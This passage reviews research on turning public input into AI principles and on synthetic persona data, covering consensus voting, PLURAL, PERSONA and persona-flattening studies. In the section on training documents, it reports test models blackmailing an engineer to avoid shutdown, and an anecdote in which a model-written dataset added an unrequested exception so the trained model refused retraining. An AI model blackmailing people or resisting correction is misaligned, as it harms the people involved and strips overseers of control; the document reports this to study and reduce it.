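Organisers also influence the outcome before anyone votes. Huang and colleagues wrote the first 21 statements, although they doubt that these made much difference among 275. They also removed proposals they thought training on principles couldn't implement, including one that the AI should report illegal activity. OpenAI picked the prompts and wrote the responses. In the budget study, the four priorities under "AI and Privacy" were consent, limits on government surveillance, using less personal data, and people's ownership of their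 data, so someone who thinks privacy rules already hold back useful AI had no priority to fund that matched their view. Participants could propose their own statements on Polis, which makes it harder for organisers to leave out a view entirely.

Filtering by consensus also takes away people's influence over the questions that divide them. Two of the statements that failed for lack of agreement between the groups were that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Leaving both out isn't neutral, because the model will still have to answer questions about vaccination and taxes, and without a principle, its answers will depend on the rest of its training.

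*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is not quite right for disagreements between the two opinion groups, because either group can block a statement that the other supports. The objection is much stronger for a minority that the software doesn't identify as a group. Suppose 10% of the people in each group belong to a small religion, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Its score is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, well above the cut-off, so the statement still becomes a principle.

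Adding groups also makes it harder for a statement to pass. If 88% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.77 with two groups and passes, but 0.68 with three groups and fails. A developer who wants to protect a particular minority could count it as a separate group, though this would mean fewer principles. The developer could also keep the statements that divided people and write more than one constitution. OpenAI mentions this as future work, with several default behaviours that reflect different values.

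### From principles to training documents

A developer can use principles to choose between responses, and can also have a model write documents about those principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how well writing such documents works. Its principles came from the current version of Claude's constitution, which Anthropic describes as a statement of its own intentions for the model, so the results are about turning principles into data, not about public input.

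In fictional scenarios used to test earlier models, a model that was about to be shut down sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent the shutdown. To stop this behavior, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations. This reduced misconduct across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

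Another dataset achieved the same improvement with a small fraction of the text, even though it didn't resemble the tests at all. In its conversations, a person, not the AI, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and had a model invent a difficult situation for each. The model drafted and improved the person's request, then wrote a reply. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside that section and rewrote the reply to fit. Without this last step, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%, so asking for replies in the spirit of the constitution was not enough.

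The researchers also trained models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI systems that follow it. Training on a large set of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents were better than question-and-answer conversations at teaching a model what the constitution contains.

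Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of a constitution also tended to answer open questions in line with it and to commit blackmail less often, so they had not simply memorised it. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked "what do you think?". Some of what they had learned about Claude's values evidently didn't carry over to how they described their own values.

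The model that writes the documents can change the principle. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to generate documents that would make a model accept correction and retraining, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception Lundqvist hadn't asked for, which allowed a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The trained model went on refusing objectionable retraining in every test. This is one person's anecdote, and other causes could explain the failure, but it is a good reason to read a sample of the documents before training on them, particularly if the principle came from a public that can't check them.

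Passing the blackmail tests also doesn't show whether a model would apply "reflects all sides of a situation" as the people who voted for it would, because people with very different values agree that an AI shouldn't blackmail engineers, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Even for Anthropic's own principles, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might follow a principle about balance when someone asks about abortion and ignore it when it summarises the news or helps draft a law.

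To find such gaps, a developer would have to show the people who agreed on the principles the finished model's answers across many kinds of task. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't establish whether a proposed rule reflects people's wishes without asking them directly about the rule and its effects on the model, which it hasn't done. Huang and colleagues had people compare their finished models, but only for helpfulness and harmlessness.

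## Generating synthetic data that speaks for different people

A developer can use a model to write training data that reflects the views of, for example, Brazilian factory workers or elderly Indian farmers. The developer can specify whose view to express by naming a demographic group, inventing a person, or supplying a real person's survey answers. The model has to infer any part of the view that the developer doesn't supply.

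### From a group's name to a person's answers

The shortest prompt names only a group, such as American women. The model then has to fill in the woman's politics, religion and income, as well as her opinions.

An invented persona gives the model more information to work from. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes PersonaHub, a collection of a billion personas drawn from web data. According to The Decoder, the researchers derived some personas from web texts and others from relationships with existing personas, so a nurse could lead to a patient. The collection mainly adds variety to mathematics problems, instructions and similar material. It hardly matters there whether a real nurse would have written the same thing, but it matters much more when the data is supposed to show what people value.

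*NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes other personas, called Nemotron-Personas, that match census and administrative figures. The chip company NVIDIA has used them to make chat and safety data. The company NTT DATA used the Japanese version to turn 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy at answering questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%.

But a census doesn't record opinions, and the datasets that do usually cover different people. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that such data can't be combined into realistic individuals. If half of a town's residents drive and half support car-free streets, we can't tell from those two figures whether the drivers are the opponents. A model has to guess, and may well choose the combination that fits the stereotype.

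In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used personas to make preference data. They created 1,586 personas by taking demographic details from US census survey records, adding personality traits and core values, and having GPT-4 invent the rest. GPT-4 answered questions from the PRISM dataset and then rewrote each answer to suit a persona. They recorded the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time.

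Castricato and colleagues also asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas. Agreement between the participants' choices and GPT-4's was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement, so both imagined these personas in similar ways. But a participant imitating a retired farmer can rely on the same stereotype as the model, and no retired farmer checked the choices.

Sorting people into fixed groups can stereotype them, so Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) started instead from individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. A newer dataset uses survey answers to produce preference data on a large scale.

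### How PLURAL turns a survey into preference data

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. To identify the questions about values, the researchers first followed the psychologist Milton Rokeach in separating prescriptive beliefs about how people should behave ("children should be obedient") from descriptive ones (whether an election was rigged) and from basic convictions such as belief in God. Two of the researchers independently sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions and agreed on 79.7% of them. They kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had called prescriptive and added six after discussion, for a total of 41.

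Next they sampled 100 people per country, matching the population on combinations of sex, four age bands and three levels of education. In simulations, 100 people had been enough to match these combinations closely. But a sample this small can misrepresent a country's views. If 30% of a country holds a view, the share in the sample could easily be nine points too high or low, and a view held by 1% has roughly a 37% chance of being absent.

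For each person and each group of questions, a model received the person's demographic details and answers. It then wrote five realistic situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice, each with a reply the person would prefer and one they would reject. It was instructed to take sides and to argue well for both replies. Models then expanded each short reply into a full answer. This gives 100 × 41 × 5 = 20,500 items per country, or about 500,000 for the 25 countries in the dataset.

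One published item concerns a strike:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Person | A woman in Brazil, aged 50–59, with lower secondary education, in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people |
| Survey answer | Would never join an unofficial strike |
| Question to the AI | Her coworkers may strike unofficially over safety after two accidents in a month. She fears losing her job. What should she do? |
| Preferred reply | Don't join. Report the dangers to the company or a government agency, because strikers without union backing can be dismissed. |
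| Rejected reply | Consider joining. Management can't dismiss everyone, and the next accident could be worse. |

Agarwal and colleagues publish the item without the survey answer, so the second row is an inference. The survey asks whether people have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or never would, and the preferred reply fits the last option.

If that is right, only the word "never" in this item came from the woman, and the model added the accidents, her fear of dismissal and all the reasons. Her reason for refusing to strike might have been loyalty to her employer or distrust of the organisers, and she might have made an exception after two accidents. The model was given only one group of questions at a time, so it couldn't use the rest of her answers to infer her reasons.

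The full reply also contains the phrase "based on the position you've shared", although the woman in the scenario hasn't shared one. The phrase probably comes from the second step, where the prompt gave the model a position to maintain. A model trained on many replies like this could learn to attribute opinions to users who never expressed them.

### Testing the dataset and the models

Agarwal and colleagues read 50 items by hand and judged that 98% were faithful to the survey question and the direction of the person's answer. Most of the errors they noticed were in details, such as Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. They also checked whether similar people always received the same scenario. Among about 150,000 pairs of questions written for similar people, only 3.3% were close in meaning.

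Agarwal and colleagues tested whether differences between countries survived the conversion by training a classifier to guess from the synthetic replies which of five countries a person came from. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time, so a much higher accuracy would show that the replies still differ by country. They conclude that the differences survived.

Their test of diversity within countries is weaker. They measured how far apart people were in the survey and in the synthetic data, and found similar patterns of spread. But they first divided each distance by the average for its dataset, so the test wouldn't have detected it if the model had made everyone half as different from everyone else. The test also compares only the overall pattern of distances. A more informative test would check whether two people who gave similar survey answers also ended up close together in the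 synthetic data.

The researchers then trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries. They compared its answers with the country's scores in GLOBE, a study of culture based on surveys of middle managers. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 7 on one of nine dimensions, such as assertiveness, and the researchers calculated

error = (1/9) Σ |model's average score − country's score|, summed over the nine dimensions

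Training reduced this error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by 6.3% at most, and giving it the country's nine scores often didn't help. Training on the Community Alignment dataset helped moderately for India but not for Brazil, although it provided more examples than PLURAL for both countries.

Agarwal and colleagues also used PersonaHub as a baseline. Searching it for "india" found only about 1,300 personas, so they compared models trained on 5,000 items from each source. The error fell by 7.0% with PersonaHub and by 18.1% with PLURAL. This is good evidence that real survey answers add something that invented personas lack, at least for a country's average values.

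It is less clear how much the models learned about each country in particular. The five countries' GLOBE profiles were 0.494 points apart on average, but the five trained models were 0.089 apart, about 18% as much. For India, the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, so the model's scores must have moved by at least 0.36 points on average. Much of that movement was probably common to all five models. Scoring the Brazilian model against India's profile would show how much of the improvement depends on Indian answers. When the researchers used two rounds of supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, the models kept 30% of the variation between countries, so some of the lost variation comes from the training method.

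### What "typical of your country" measures

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers without knowing which model had written them. Participants preferred the PLURAL model to the untrained one with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result wasn't statistically significant.

The "preferred" answer here is the one evaluators chose as "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, whether or not they shared those values. One scenario asked whether to apply for a senior job in competition with several coworkers. Suppose 70 out of 100 Japanese evaluators would apply, but 80 of them think most Japanese people would hold back to keep the peace. The model would then score higher for holding back, even though most evaluators would apply. One real evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises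 harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

The question can also lead evaluators to reward local detail. One evaluator called an answer "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp group for organising a family reunion. The detail is convincing, but people with very different ideas about family use WhatsApp.

It made sense to ask the evaluators about the country, because 52 of the 68 Indian evaluators were under 30 and 53 were men, so their own values would be a poor guide to the nation's. They may still know something about how other Indians think, but they can only guess as outsiders about older women in villages, and the Integrated Values Survey already contains those women's answers. The researchers could have left some survey questions out of the training data and checked the model against them. They also asked the evaluators which answer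 matched their own values, but they don't report the results.

PLURAL does not separate legitimate views from illegitimate ones. If a survey respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains arguments for that position. Agarwal and colleagues leave others to decide what to do with such items.

### Flattened groups and missing individuals

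The best-known evidence against synthetic respondents comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). The researchers asked 3,200 people in the United States, across 16 demographic identities, open-ended questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. Some answered for themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then had four models from 2023 answer as members of each group.

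For the question about life in America, Wang and colleagues used six measures of similarity to compare each model's answers with group members' own answers and with outsiders' imitations of them. When the models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely identifies its author's background. When a text does mention blindness, a sighted person may have written it.

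The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. The GPT models tended to use only three of five answer categories across 100 attempts. Making word choice more random didn't solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. For Black men and women, using a typical name instead of naming the group usually brought answers closer to what group members said about themselves, but differences remained.

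These models are old, but newer ones have a similar problem. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real people in 28 European countries. Each persona contained one person's characteristics and personal values, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini used it to answer 15 questions that the same person had answered. The variation in people's answers has two parts:

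total variance = variance between the average answers of different profiles + average variance among people with the same profile

Among real people, the persona accounted for only 0.192 of the variance, so about four fifths came from differences between people with similar profiles. On the same human scale, the persona produced a variance of 0.617 in Gemini's answers and 0.468 in GPT-5-mini's, so the models exaggerated how much a person's profile determines what they think. Asking a model the same question again added variation equal to only 12% of the individual variation found among people.

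Suppose 60 of 100 people with the same profile favour higher taxes and 40 oppose them. If a model correctly identifies the most common answer and gives it 100 times, the dataset will show the whole group agreeing. Simulating a second profile the same way, this time one where most people oppose higher taxes, would add variety to the data, but each group would still appear unanimous when its real members disagree.

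A synthetic dataset can have the right share of each answer and still contain combinations of answers that no real person gives. Suppose half the people in a country answer yes to two questions and the other half answer no to both. If half the synthetic respondents answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and the other half do the reverse, each question still splits 50/50, but no synthetic respondent matches anyone in the country.

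Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed the respondent coverage gap, which measures how well a synthetic group covers a real population. For each real person, they find the synthetic person with the most similar answers to 100 questions. They take the distance within which 95% of real people have a synthetic match, and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours. A result of 1 means that the synthetic group covers the population as well as another sample of real people would.

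| Source of the answers | World Values Survey, US sample | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also links pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The two statistical methods had an advantage over the language models because they had access to the real answers. Still, a developer who already has a survey can apparently generate more realistic synthetic people with simple statistics than with these models. Correcting the models' answers to match the real shares helped but left a gap, as did generating 10,000 people per group instead of 100 with the three models tested at that scale.

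### What defenders can claim

Supporters of synthetic respondents have good results for group averages. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites work by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3 was given the backgrounds of real American voters, and its answers correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94. In 57 product surveys that Suchecki and Florès review, a model reproduced the ranking of products about 90% as well as a repeat survey of people would.

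These successes are compatible with the failures. Gemini's synthetic answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. Real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the average for their profile, so the models are better than a randomly chosen member of a group at giving the group's typical answer. That is useful for comparing broad groups or finding badly worded questions, which are among the uses that Suchecki and Florès recommend, but much less useful for a dataset meant to contain the disagreement within a group.

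Some defenders think more detailed personas will solve the problem. *DeepPersona* (2025) reports that richer profiles brought simulated citizens' personality scores 17% closer to real data. Suchecki and Florès warn that more detail may only make the answers more predictable. When they removed the three most influential details from each persona, the models relied heavily on a few of the remaining ones.

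Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites an earlier study of simulated Singaporeans, in which the simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. A dataset built from such simulations would be least reliable for some of the people a developer might especially want to add.

The strongest defence of synthetic people limits them to finding views and problems a developer would otherwise miss. *Persona Generators* (2026) builds personas that cover the full range of opinion, including rare and hostile views, so that developers can use the personas to test their products. It recommends using them alongside human participants. Wang and colleagues also consider this use easier to justify, because nobody treats the output as evidence of what a group thinks. They found that it doesn't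 require demographic labels, since random personas with hobbies and pets usually produced a wider range of answers.

### Losing rare views when models train on models

A model trained on a synthetic dataset that underrepresents a view may write the next dataset. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) argue that small biases can build up when models train repeatedly on their own output. They don't test this, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen and when human data would prevent it.

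Rare views can disappear by chance. If one person in 1,000 holds a view and a model that imitates people perfectly writes 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them expresses it. A model trained only on those examples has no way to recover the view. Bias makes the loss faster. Suppose 10% of human examples express a view, but each model expresses it only half as often as its training data does. After ten rounds, the share in the training data depends on what the developer adds each time:

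| Training data in each round | Share expressing the view after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 0.01% |
| One tenth new human data, the rest model output | 1.8% |
| All earlier data, plus an equal-sized batch of model output | 3.4% |
| Half new human data, half model output | 6.7% |

In general, let p be the share among people, λ the fraction of new human data in each round, and c the fraction of the view that the model retains (here 0.5). The share then settles at

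λp / (1 − (1 − λ)c)

If the model has no bias, c is 1 and the view's share stays at p on average, however little human data the developer adds. The human data also lets a view return after it has disappeared by chance. If the model is biased, human data keeps the view from vanishing but doesn't restore its full share. Keeping the original human data while adding more synthetic data only slows the decline, because the human fraction keeps shrinking.

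All of this assumes that the new data comes from people and includes the view. Model-written web pages don't qualify, nor does a survey that missed the people concerned. The halving is hypothetical, but there is reason to expect some bias, since the models trained on PLURAL kept less than a third of the differences between countries.

In a dataset like PLURAL, each item starts from a person's survey answer, so the generating model's tendencies can't easily change how many people oppose strikes. But the survey answers don't determine the reasons the model gives in the replies. If people in Brazil oppose strikes for ten different reasons and the model always writes about job security, the other nine are lost in the first round.

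### Speaking for people who never took part

The Brazilian woman agreed to answer a survey, but nobody asked her whether a model should argue against strikes on her behalf. Other synthetic people have an even weaker connection to anyone's consent. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from open social media posts. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records. Most do not describe a real person, but some draw on biographies, reviews and surveys, and others on self-reports from people who consented.

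In *Cheap science, real harm*, Birhane argues that replacing people with synthetic data can't increase diversity, because models flatten differences and lean towards Western values. The research then replaces marginalised people with caricatures of them. One of Birhane's examples is a United Nations University proposal to simulate refugees in Chad and Sudan. Carla Fissardi argues in *From Synthetic Data to the Reshaping of Approaches to Representation*, on the Blog of the APA, that companies that fill gaps with generated data gain a reputation for inclusion while real people lose the power to represent themselves.

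Better models could in principle answer the objection about caricature but not the one about self-representation, because even a perfectly accurate simulation of refugees would leave refugees without a say. Wang and colleagues connect the second objection to the history of disability, where relatives and carers of autistic people have often argued for medical treatment while autistic people wanted inclusion and less stigma.

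A defender could reply that every survey represents people who never took part, with a sample of 1,000 standing for millions, and that few people think this wrongs them. But a good survey gives everyone in the population some chance of selection, and the people selected can refuse, object to the question or say something unexpected, none of which a persona can do. The reply therefore works better for PLURAL than for PersonaHub or PERSONA, though even PLURAL's respondents had no chance to reject the arguments a model wrote for them.

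Defenders can also point out that interviews may be dangerous or too expensive, and that leaving a group out of the data doesn't represent it either. This is a good argument when the realistic alternative is having no data about the group, for instance when testing whether a refugee service's chatbot understands common problems. It doesn't justify using simulated refugees to decide what refugees want from the service. Where members of a group are available, a developer could pay some of them to review the synthetic items and correct or remove them as needed. This would take far fewer people than writing the whole dataset by hand.

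Survey data also comes with legal conditions. Kumagae and Kaneko used two surveys under terms that limited the data to research and prohibited redistributing the files or investigating individual respondents. A company that wants to sell a model trained on items derived from such answers has to check whether the terms allow it.

### Checks a maker should publish

Reading a few items won't reveal these problems, so whoever makes a dataset that claims to represent people should publish at least the following:

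- where each view came from, which parts a model added, and the prompts and models that produced them
- how much of the variation a person's profile explains in the synthetic data and among real people
- the respondent coverage gap, along with the same measure in reverse, which identifies synthetic people who resemble nobody
- results for each group separately, with the number of real people behind them
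- judgments from members of each group about whether the items express their own views
- how much of the diversity remains after training
- the proportion of human data, and whether earlier models' output went into the generator
- what the people behind the data agreed to, and whether they can withdraw

The coverage measures require complete sets of answers from individuals, so a developer who starts from group labels would first have to find a suitable survey. This is reasonable, because without individual answers the developer has no evidence that the synthetic people resemble real ones.

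PLURAL meets several of these conditions. Agarwal and colleagues publish their prompts, classification of the survey questions and the 50 items they checked by hand. They also report that training removed most of the differences between countries. They could add the evaluators' answers about their own values, which they have already collected.
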